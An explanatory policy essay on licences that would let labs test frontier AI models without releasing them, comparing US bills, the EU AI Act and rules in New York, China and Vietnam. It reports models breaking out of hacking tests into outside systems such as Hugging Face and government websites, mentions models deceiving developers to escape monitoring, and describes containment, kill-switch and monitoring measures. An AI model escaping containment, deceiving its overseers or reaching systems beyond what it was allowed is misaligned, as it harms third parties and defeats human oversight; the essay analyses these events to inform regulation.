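# Licences to test powerful AI models without the right to release them

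## What a testing licence is

A testing licence is a time-limited permission to run specified experiments on a specified AI model, with no right to sell or release it. The holder might be the company that built the model, an outside researcher or a public laboratory. Similar permissions already exist for other risky technologies. In the United States, the builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it and must fly it under extra restrictions.

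The argument for doing the same with AI concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models about as capable as the most advanced ones of their time, or more so. Developers often don't know what these models can do until they test them. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called this the "unexpected capabilities problem" in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies. As developers add computing power and data, a model's average error on its training task falls smoothly, but particular skills can appear quite suddenly. The paper's examples were arithmetic puzzles, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Other researchers dispute whether these jumps are real, as the white paper acknowledged. Even without sudden jumps, the problem would remain, because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for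 anyone to test them all, and it can gain abilities after training, when somebody connects it to a search engine or tells it to reason step by step.

Anthropic had not trained its model Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's skill at hacking came from general training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers tried to measure that skill in 2026, no public test of writing exploits (working attacks on software flaws) was hard enough, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Academics soon built harder tests. One used 41 already repaired flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full control of the program in 21 cases, and no other model did so in any case under the same conditions.

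If a legislature forbids anyone to run a model like that without approval, to keep it off the market until someone has shown it to be safe, the ban also stops the tests the regulator needs to decide whether to approve it. Anderljung and colleagues worried about a milder version of this problem, in which rules on development could hinder research into reliability and safety and so worsen the problem they were meant to solve. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities. In a summary of the white paper under the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether licensing was justified or feasible at the time.

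A testing licence is a way out of the trap, but it would not reveal all of a model's unknown abilities. The white paper quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that some of a model's abilities come to light only after a million people have used it. A few dozen licensed testers will find fewer abilities than a million users would.

### A licence needs a prohibition

A licence to test has an effect only where testing is otherwise forbidden, and no rule forbids most tests of AI models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the European Union's AI Act, the new laws on frontier models in California and New York, and a proposed US federal law. All four impose duties to assess, report or hand over information, but none requires a developer to get a regulator's consent before testing its own model on its own premises. The federal proposal's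 ban covers only "deployment", which the bill defines as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. Rules elsewhere are often looser still. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* describes the frameworks in several key Asia-Pacific jurisdictions as largely voluntary principles.

Companies in most countries can now test their own models without permission, so a testing licence has to come with a stricter law or after one. The licence is a relaxation compared with a ban on running powerful models, but in a country with no ban, requiring a licence before testing takes away a freedom that laboratories now have, and the burden falls hardest on small ones. Disagreements about testing licences are sometimes about which of these two situations applies.

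### The stages of a model's life

A law can require permission at five points, and the choice fixes how much work a testing licence has to do.

At the training stage the model does not exist yet, so regulators have to go by the size of the training run, measured in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations it uses). ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a training licence for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a much stricter draft treaty, which would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs above 10²². Scher and colleagues write that they would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for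 AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a less strict scheme, in which companies would first notify the government of a planned run. Later they would submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually they might need approval, as rocket launches do.

Possessing a finished model is a hazard even if its owner never uses it, because anyone who gets hold of its weights, the numbers learned in training, can run it. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted the weights online. Anderljung and colleagues point to the American rules on dangerous pathogens as a precedent for regulating possession. Most people who hold, use or transfer the listed organisms must register, pass security checks and accept inspections.

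Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, for example to write code or do research. It can last for months. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before the public did. This stage is the hardest to separate from testing, because ordinary work can reveal behaviour that a formal review misses. Anthropic added a 24-hour review before the wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored everyday use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

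Developers can also give partners limited access to a model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their own software first, and withheld general release. Such access already counts as deployment in California and New York, because both states' laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party. Giving a model to an outside tester may therefore count as deployment even though running the same test in-house would not.

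Most existing and proposed rules apply at public release. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) proposes a mandatory government check at this point in the United States. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, President Trump has already taken control of frontier releases there without a statute. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats publishing a model's weights and selling access through an interface as separate things to approve. This seems right, since a company can switch off an interface but cannot recall published weights.

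If the law requires permission only for public release, a developer needs no licence to test a model in house. If it requires permission to train or possess a model, every test needs a licence, and that licence may have to cover making the model as well as examining it. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, a technical body could authorise safety evaluations, along with training runs above the treaty's limit.

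### One hacking test under four legal tools

Lawmakers have four ways to let a test go ahead under a strict law, and people often use the names loosely. A hypothetical example helps to distinguish the four.

A laboratory has just trained a new model and wants to know how good it is at hacking. It plans to test the model on 40 known software flaws that have already been fixed, using machines with no internet connection and allowing two hours for each flaw. It will use a version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide the ability it wants to measure. The law forbids anyone to run a model this large until the regulator has approved it.

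A research exemption is a clause that places research or testing outside a law without requiring an application, so a laboratory can start work immediately. The EU's AI Act has one such clause for systems that serve only scientific research and another for research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or goes into service. The laboratory judges whether its own work qualifies, and the regulator may never hear of the model. It becomes unclear whether the exemption still applies if staff start using the model to write code for their daily work. Kwon and Casper think this kind of commercial use should fall outside the scientific exemption. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment at all.

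A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator supervises a product's testing for a limited time under an agreed plan, sometimes with relief from rules or fines. The laboratory competes for a place. The Future of Privacy Forum describes groups of four to twenty participants, periods of three months to two years, and some preference for start-ups. Utah can exempt participants from state rules for up to two years, while France's data protection authority has mainly given advice. Advice does not lift a ban, so the hacking test would remain illegal in a sandbox like France's. Sandboxes also exist chiefly to help products reach customers, and the hacking test has no customers.

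With a waiver, the regulator suspends a named rule for a named applicant, usually for a fixed time and on conditions. The laboratory would ask for relief from the ban on running large models. The best-known proposal is the SANDBOX Act, introduced in the US Congress by Senator Ted Cruz in 2025, which is mostly a waiver scheme despite its title. Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations* reports a two-year term with four possible renewals, up to ten years in all, for applicants who show that the benefits outweigh the risks. The draft wording in Nextgov/FCW's *Draft bill from Ted Cruz would establish a federal AI sandbox* (2025) covers companies that want to "test, experiment, or temporarily provide to consumers" an AI product. Under that wording, the laboratory could run its hacking test and also sell the model temporarily.

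A testing licence leaves the ban in place but allows specific tests. The laboratory describes the 40 attacks, the machines and the people, and the regulator permits only those. If an employee uses the model to write the company's software, the company breaks the law just as it would without a licence. The regulator also learns that the model exists, which it would not have learned under the exemption. Kwon and Casper describe present law as circular, because officials can demand documents about an internal system only if they already know whom to ask. Licence applications solve this problem for honest applicants, but officials still won't know about developers that test in secret.

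A waiver with strict enough conditions is effectively a testing licence, and an exemption that requires prior notice has some of the features of one. The distinction depends on whether someone outside the laboratory has to agree before testing starts, and on what they agree to.

### What the licence has to settle

Any testing licence has to fix nine things. For the hacking test they might read as follows.

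| Term | In the hacking case |
|---|---|
| Holder | The laboratory, with a list of staff who may use the model |
| Model | One set of weights, plus the version without refusal training |
| Permitted experiments | Attacks on the 40 repaired flaws; harder tests of the same kind after notice to the regulator |
| Place | Listed machines in one building |
| Commercial ban | No sale, no access for partners, no use in the company's own work |
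| Containment | No route from the test machines to any outside system |
| Reporting | Full results at the end; any escape within 24 hours |
| Duration | 90 days |
| End | The laboratory locks the weights away, deletes them or applies for a further permission |

Several of these are hard to get right. Developers keep adjusting their models, and Kwon and Casper describe how many trivial changes can add up to a system that the original assessment no longer fits. A licence therefore needs a rule for when a changed model counts as a new one. The list of experiments can become outdated just as quickly. If a regulator had approved only the public exploit tests that existed when Mythos Preview was new, the laboratory's tests would have been too easy to measure the danger, so the invented licence leaves room for harder ones. Containment can also fail, as it did in 2026 when Anthropic's models broke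 into real systems during hacking tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

### Who wants one

A testing licence would let developers lawfully keep testing a model when a stricter law would otherwise halt work on it. They would also know, rather than guess, whether their work counts as research.

Safety researchers want to study dangerous behaviour directly, which can mean building a dangerous model on purpose. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* compares this to experiments that make a virus more harmful in order to understand it.

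Supporters of a pause in AI development, including Scher and colleagues, need to exempt safety evaluations from their ban. Otherwise, a ban lasting decades would halt the research that might justify lifting it.

Governments would learn who holds which models and what those models can do. At the testing stage, most governments now depend on what the companies choose to tell them.

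## Which tests would need permission

Developers can now test their own models freely, but five proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law, would add controls. They range from a criminal ban on possessing certain models to a shutdown power that would not restrict testing. Whether a test would need permission depends on the stage at which a rule applies and whether it exempts research.

Congress is unlikely to settle the matter soon. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI regulation with President Trump in September, but it is voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump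 can veto what they pass. Any bill that hasn't passed by January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, perhaps with different wording.

### A ban on possessing the model

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) would apply earliest in a model's life. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody could develop or deploy such a system. People who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving the company.

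The bill's rules on "precursor" traits matter more for testing than its ban on superintelligence. Del Schlangen writes in the libertarian magazine Reason that a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. One is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Another concerns getting round restrictions to hack into computers. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and the ban on deployment covers use inside the company.

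Under this rule, a laboratory that runs the hacking test from the previous section, trying its new model on 40 repaired software flaws, will probably learn that it possesses a banned system if the model does well. Promising not to sell the model wouldn't make possessing it legal. Skipping the test isn't safe either. Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and recklessness in American criminal law usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. A laboratory with good reason to suspect that its model can hack would therefore be in trouble for keeping it untested. Its safest course would be to delete the model or never train it.

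That is close to what the sponsors want. In November Casar wrote, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). But even under a ban, some testing has to happen to find out which systems it covers. The definition of superintelligence includes a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities. The obvious way to check this is to try modifying the model, for example with extra training or better tools, and a researcher who succeeds has developed a banned system.

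The sponsors' plan also creates a need for lawful testers. It would set up a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Confirming that a capability is gone requires testing the model before and after the removal, and somebody must legally hold the model during that work. Sanders and Casar's summary lists no exception for research or evaluation, but a summary that short could easily omit one. If the bill has no such exception, the agency would need something like a testing licence to carry out its duties.

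The ban on funding would apply to people who never work on a model themselves. For example, a foundation that paid safety researchers to build a dangerous model for study could commit the same offence as the researchers.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the new agency is running and has rules and a process for reviewing models. Asking a finished model questions involves no development, but the hacking test requires training the model further so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and a prosecutor could call that development. Because the pause would start before the agency could issue licences, the law would need an interim arrangement for tests already under way, unless the bill has an exception.

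Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which sounds much like a trait on their list. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, meaning AI that designs better AI. This narrower ban would leave most tests unrestricted, but it would create a problem for tests of whether a model can do AI research. In these tests, a tester gives the model research problems and watches how far it gets. If the test is realistic and the model succeeds, it has done automated AI research. The ban would therefore need to permit small amounts of such research under supervision.

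### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, 2026 (Targeted News Service), would apply at a much later stage, requiring companies to get approval before they release an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The approval requirement makes MONITOR the only full licensing scheme of the three. Hashim and colleagues describe it as putting the Trump administration's present practice into law.

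Under a rule like this, the laboratory can run its hacking test without permission, because nobody outside it will use the model. The test is also a step towards approval, because MONITOR relies on independent verification organisations (private bodies that check developers' work), which will want evidence of what the model can do.

A testing licence would be useful only for trials outside the developer's laboratory and before general release. Suppose the developer wants 40 outside organisations to try the model on their own software for three months, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. That might count as release and need full approval, even though one purpose of the trial is to gather evidence for the approval decision. Drug regulators routinely face this problem, because a company can't show that a drug works in patients without giving it to patients. A licence for a limited trial,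 with named participants and an end date, would let the developer collect the evidence first. If "release" means only general release, developers won't need such a licence, but they could then give a model to any number of selected partners without approval.

### Government tests before internal use

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists the act's aims, including safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The discussion draft, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three proposals, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal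 and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

The reason Jacobs gave in her statement is that AI companies set their own rules while their models escape from tests and hack into other firms' systems. A check at public release comes too late to prevent this.

The draft would make the line between testing and internal deployment important in law for the first time. Consider three things that the laboratory's staff might do with the new model in its first week:

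- They run the 40 attacks on isolated machines and record the scores. This looks like testing.
- They ask the model to search the company's own software for flaws, and then repair what it finds. They learn how good it is at hacking, and they also get useful work out of it.
- They let 50 engineers use it for ordinary programming and watch the logs for strange behaviour. The company would probably call this a trial, and a regulator might call it deployment.

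The last case matters because everyday use can reveal what a formal review misses, as it did with Mythos Preview. Read strictly, the SAFE AI draft would postpone everyday use until the government's evaluators had finished, so they would have to decide without the kind of evidence that was most informative for Mythos Preview. A testing licence could let the 50 engineers start earlier, with a time limit and full logging, before the company used the model more widely.

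The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, limit the inputs to development, or require set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this amounts to a power to ban fully automated AI research. Safety tests use computing power too, so if that computing power counted against a developer's input limit, the developer would have a reason to run fewer tests. CAISI could exempt licensed tests from the limit, but it would then need to check that developers were not passing off development as testing.

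Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency halting orders. During those 18 months, the government could stop a test it knew about, but it would have no regular way of learning about tests.

### An emergency power over development

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, requires no permission for tests. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Its text is still useful here because its provisions do not all treat testing the same way.

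As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties would fall on developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. These companies would have to write and follow a safety framework describing how they decide whether to deploy a model or use it internally. The companies would make both decisions themselves, and outside auditors would check whether they follow their frameworks.

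"Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, but not if the third party receives it "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model". A developer could therefore give a model to an outside laboratory for the hacking test without deploying it. This would remove the doubt, raised in the previous section, about whether sharing a model with a tester counts as release. Because evaluation only has to be the primary purpose, a bank that receives the model to evaluate it and repairs some of its own systems along the way would probably still qualify, but a bank that uses it for a year and writes a short report at the end probably would not.

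The list of "critical safety incidents" also has one exception for tests. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts as an incident, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke the deception. Otherwise, researchers would have to report every test that succeeded in provoking it. Theft of the weights, serious harm and loss of control have no such exception. If the model breaks out of the hacking test, the developer has lost control of it, which is an incident whatever the purpose of the test. This distinction seems right, because the researchers intended the deception but not the escape.

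The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing, using and deploying a model. It requires a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A test could meet that standard, so an official could stop it. But the official would have to know about the test and show that the danger was present or impending, whereas under a licence the laboratory would have to show beforehand that its precautions were good enough.

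The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by the same two representatives, included a voluntary federal programme for testing models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Such a programme can produce the same tests as a licence, but only for companies that want to take part.

### Exemptions in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is in force, so its exemptions already shape what laboratories do. Its duties for general-purpose models are heaviest for those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Three clauses exempt research and testing from these duties, and laboratories do not have to apply for the exemptions.

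Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions, which has separate rules. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

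The laboratory's hacking test would not qualify under Article 2(6), because the company hopes to sell the model and so did not build it solely for science. It would qualify under Article 2(8), because the model is not on the market and the test machines are isolated. Even if the laboratory connected the machines to the internet, this dangerous experiment might fall outside the bar on real-world testing. The Act defines such testing as trying a system for its "intended purpose" to check that it meets the Act's requirements, and no developer declares breaking into computers as the purpose of a general-purpose model. Legislators wrote the real-world rules with products such as hiring software in mind.

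The clauses become even less clear when researchers publish. Suppose a university group trains a model to study deception and submits a paper to a machine-learning conference. Reviewers like to check results, so the group uploads the weights to a public website where anyone can download them. The group's purpose was scientific, but a company can now build a product on the model, which makes it harder to say that the model serves science alone.

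Whether the group has placed its model on the market is just as uncertain. The Act defines this as supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A university that shares a model with other scientists does not look commercial, but a company's research department that uploads the same model might, because the publication helps the company recruit staff and attract customers. Many papers have authors from both kinds of institution. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, a 2025 position paper by Alina Wernick and Kristof Meding, argues that the Act can apply to far more research than scientists realise, and that its scientific exemptions do not fit the way AI researchers work.

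The research is already legal, but a testing licence could help by setting out in writing, before publication, what the group may share and with whom. A group that wants to publish its weights might be refused, since a licence without the right to release a model can't authorise a public download. The group could still publish its results and let reviewers examine the model through a controlled interface.

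The Act is also inconsistent about models in training. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. That can happen during training, months before release. But Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in development. This conflict makes it uncertain how much the Commission can ask about a test on an unreleased model. Pistillo also considers it an open question how far the Act covers internal deployment.

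### Exemptions in New York and China

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, did not treat accredited colleges and universities as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. A university could therefore be exempt for one project and not for another. The exemption would apply if its computer scientists trained a model to study it, but probably would not cover the university then letting a company use the model commercially.

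The weakness of such an exemption is that universities can be careless with dangerous models too, and they usually have weaker security than large AI companies. The legislators could accept this risk because hardly any university can afford to train a frontier model, but that reason doesn't apply to a university that obtains one from a company.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore run the hacking test without filing anything under these measures, and could also use the model internally for as long as it liked. The exemption exists because the measures are mainly about what chatbots tell the public, not because the government considered internal work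 on powerful models and judged it safe.

### An exemption for structured testing

The clearest American example of a testing exemption is in the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that developers of the largest systems would have to keep the ability to stop or shut them down. They would report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Penalties would run to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

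A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Testers constantly provoke bad behaviour, so without this exception a good testing team would have to send the department many reports about harmless events.

But two days before the bill appeared, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. According to OpenAI, the incident happened during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. It involved a model OpenAI had not released.

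The bill might not have covered that breach. One could argue that the incident occurred outside testing because the agent left the structured test when it entered another company's computers, but OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the whole episode was part of the evaluation. The argument may not matter, because the bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and one of its two coverage tests requires at least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous year. An unreleased model has no such revenue.

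Its drafters could fix the first problem with a few words, keeping the exemption for behaviour that stays within the test environment and dropping it when a model affects any outside system. The FRONTIER Act already works roughly this way, since its exception for deception tests does not extend to loss of control. The second problem is harder to fix, because a rule that applies only to commercial products cannot cover a model that is still in testing, however the drafters define an incident.

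### Whether to exempt testing

The first argument for exemptions is delay. A laboratory that needs a licence has to wait for an official to read its application, and early on it may also have to wait for the licensing office to be set up. Hashim and colleagues think that 18 months is a very long wait for the SAFE AI draft's main measures, given how fast AI advances. A licensing office could take as long to open, and by then the laboratory would have replaced the model it wanted to test.

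Exempting researchers also prevents officials from refusing tests whose results would embarrass the government or a favoured company. In September 2026, as Lau and colleagues recount, Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" and signed the accord later that month. Researchers who study those risks would have reason to worry about a licensing office that answers to the president. Courts and appeals could reduce the danger, but even a successful appeal could delay research by a year.

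Most tests are also routine. Developers check their models on mathematics, translation and programming throughout training, often automatically. Requiring a licence for each check would add paperwork without improving safety. An exemption from AI law would also leave other laws in place. Breaking into computers is a crime however it happens, and Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks. The SAFE AI draft would add liability for unintended actions that a developer's models take against third parties.

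Opponents of exemptions answer that the riskiest work now happens before release, and that a lawsuit comes too late. Lau and colleagues mention that in September AI companies disclosed further cases of agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during testing. In a letter to Senate leaders that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups wrote that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment, and for mandatory, independent audits.

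Some developers agree with part of this. In November Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, Common Dreams reports. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. During the wait they could study the model but not use it to do research. In effect, every developer would hold a testing licence for that period without having to apply.

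California's governor's office has recommended going further by letting the state cap the computing power a company can use to have AI systems do AI research. Wiblin, who supports the plan, stresses that its proposals are recommendations to a legislature that returns on December 7. A cap would restrict companies' internal work, and the state would have to decide whether evaluating a model's research skills counts towards it.

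The incidents of 2026 show that a model can do damage outside a laboratory while its developer is only testing it, so a law that exempts tests on the assumption that they are harmless is mistaken. The incidents can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody has published the number of tests that ended without trouble. It is also uncertain whether a licence would have prevented the breaches. OpenAI did not intend the Hugging Face evaluation to reach another company, and a regulator reading the plan might have missed the risk too. But a licence would have given a second group of people the chance to spot the problem, and the government would have known that the test was happening.

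The disagreement is partly about whether mistakes can be repaired. If the worst result of a failed test is a breach that engineers can clean up and a court can punish, exemptions with strict liability are probably enough. If a failed test could release a model that copies itself and can't be recalled, damages afterwards would do little good, and someone should review the plan first. AI companies take this second possibility seriously. AP quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, as saying that oversight is becoming harder as models become more powerful.

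This evidence supports requiring a licence for some tests but not all. The existing exemptions depend on the researcher's purpose, the date of release, the type of institution or whether there are customers. They should depend on how much harm a test could do if it went wrong, and only the EU's bar on real-world testing comes close to that. A better rule would exempt tests on weaker models, and tests that need neither dangerous skills nor an outside connection. It would require a licence when a laboratory tests a very capable model with safeguards missing and a realistic chance of reaching other people's systems. Under this rule, the laboratory's isolated hacking test might need only a short notice to the regulator, while the same test with an internet connection would need permission.

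Regulators could not draw that line perfectly, because they would have to judge a model's abilities before testing them. They could rely on the previous model's results and the size of the training run, and tighten the rule if early tests gave surprising results. The approach would also burden developers more than current law does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in which most current rules centre on writing and publishing safety frameworks. A company can do that without showing anyone its plan for a particular test.

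The table sets out what a testing licence would add to each rule.

| Rule | Stage at which it acts | Exemption for research or testing | What a testing licence would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Development, possession, funding and deployment | None in the sponsors' summary | Lawful possession while testers measure, remove or destroy a banned ability |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Release | In-house tests come before the approval stage | A limited trial with outside partners before full approval |
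| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Internal and external deployment | Depends on where "internal deployment" begins | A supervised staff trial before wider internal use |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, as introduced) | Deployment, with emergency orders during development | Access mainly for evaluation is not deployment; provoked deception is not an incident | Review of hazardous tests before they start |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Incidents in systems already on sale | Incidents inside red-teaming or structured testing | Reporting and shutdown duties for unreleased models |
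| EU AI Act (in force) | Placing on the market or putting into service | Purely scientific work; testing before marketing, except in real-world conditions | Notice to officials, and a clear answer on what researchers may share |
| RAISE Act (New York, as passed in 2025) | Large developers' safety duties | Universities' academic research | Security terms for a university that obtains a frontier model |
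| Interim measures on generative AI (China, in force) | Services offered to the public | Organisations that don't serve the public | Any outside view of internal tests |

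## How regulatory sandboxes permit supervised tests

Since May 2026, Vietnamese law has let companies apply for a certificate much like a testing licence. It allows them to test an AI system within stated limits but gives them no right to put the system into normal use afterwards. The EU's AI Act offers something similar through regulatory sandboxes, although only one member state had a working sandbox by May 2026. American and British schemes mostly suspend particular rules for companies testing a product. Lawmakers designed all of these schemes for products, so frontier models don't fit them well.

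As a hypothetical example, a small company has built an assistant for hospital emergency departments. The assistant reads a nurse's notes on each new patient and suggests whom the doctors should see first. The company applies to a regulatory sandbox to try it in two hospitals for six months.

### Applying for a certificate in Vietnam

Article 21 of Vietnam's AI law (National Assembly, 2025), which took effect on March 1, 2026, provides for "controlled testing." Chapter IV of Decree 142, a government regulation in force since May 1, sets out the procedure.

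The company first has to show that its project qualifies. According to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*, the system must have something new about it, such as new technology or a new way of deploying it. The company needs a test plan covering the aims, scope, duration, participants and precautions, and it has to protect the people the test affects. The decree also requires liability insurance or an equivalent financial guarantee for any system that directly threatens life and health or could damage property on a large scale. This company would need that cover because a bad suggestion in an emergency department could kill somebody.

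Next, the company has to find the right office, which depends on the level of the test. A provincial People's Committee, the local government, handles levels 1 and 2 if the test stays inside one province, and a ministry handles them if it crosses provincial borders. Level 3 goes to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) gives examples of what puts a system on level 3, including sensitive personal data, state secrets and a direct connection to critical information infrastructure. The hospital assistant reads medical notes, so the police ministry would probably decide on it even if both hospitals were in the same city.

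The company applies online, and the authority must issue or refuse the certificate within a fixed period. Viet Nam News, citing Trần Anh Tú, a deputy director at the Ministry of Science and Technology, reports that a certificate must set the test's scope, area, duration, scale and limits, along with requirements on safety, security and data protection. It must also state what the company has to report, how the authority will monitor the test, when the authority may suspend or end it, and any legal requirements lifted or relaxed for the test. For the hospital assistant, a certificate might allow six months in two named hospitals with at most 3,000 patients, on condition that a nurse always makes the final choice.

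Tú's list covers most of what a testing licence would have to settle, but it leaves out some of the harder items. It has no rule for when an updated system counts as a new one or for what the company must do with the system after the test. It also has no ban on charging the hospitals during the test.

The authority can suspend or end a test that puts safety, security or people's legal rights at risk. The decree also imposes a general duty to report serious incidents with AI systems. According to Viet An Law, companies have 72 hours to report emergencies and loss of control, and five working days to report other serious incidents, counted from when they confirm what happened. A fuller report is due within 15 days. Taking part does not free the company from all liability, and Tú stressed that participants must keep to the approved scope and precautions.

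Article 23(8) of the decree, which Báo Mới's *AI nội địa được phép thử nghiệm trong 'vùng an toàn'* cites, limits the certificate to the six-month test and rules out any right to official deployment beyond it. VTC News' *AI tạo sinh Việt Nam có hành lang pháp lý* explains that relief from other rules also ends when the six months are over. Under Article 21 of the AI law, officials may still count the results towards the check that a system meets legal requirements, or use them as grounds to reduce some of the company's duties.

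### Certificates issued so far

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that anyone held a certificate under Decree 142. Press accounts of the September briefing at which Tú explained the procedure mention no holder. This isn't very surprising after seven months. In May, VCI Legal reported that the government was still consulting on its list of high-risk systems and that the online portal for declaring them was not yet running. A company can't easily say which duties it needs relief from until it knows which ones it will have.

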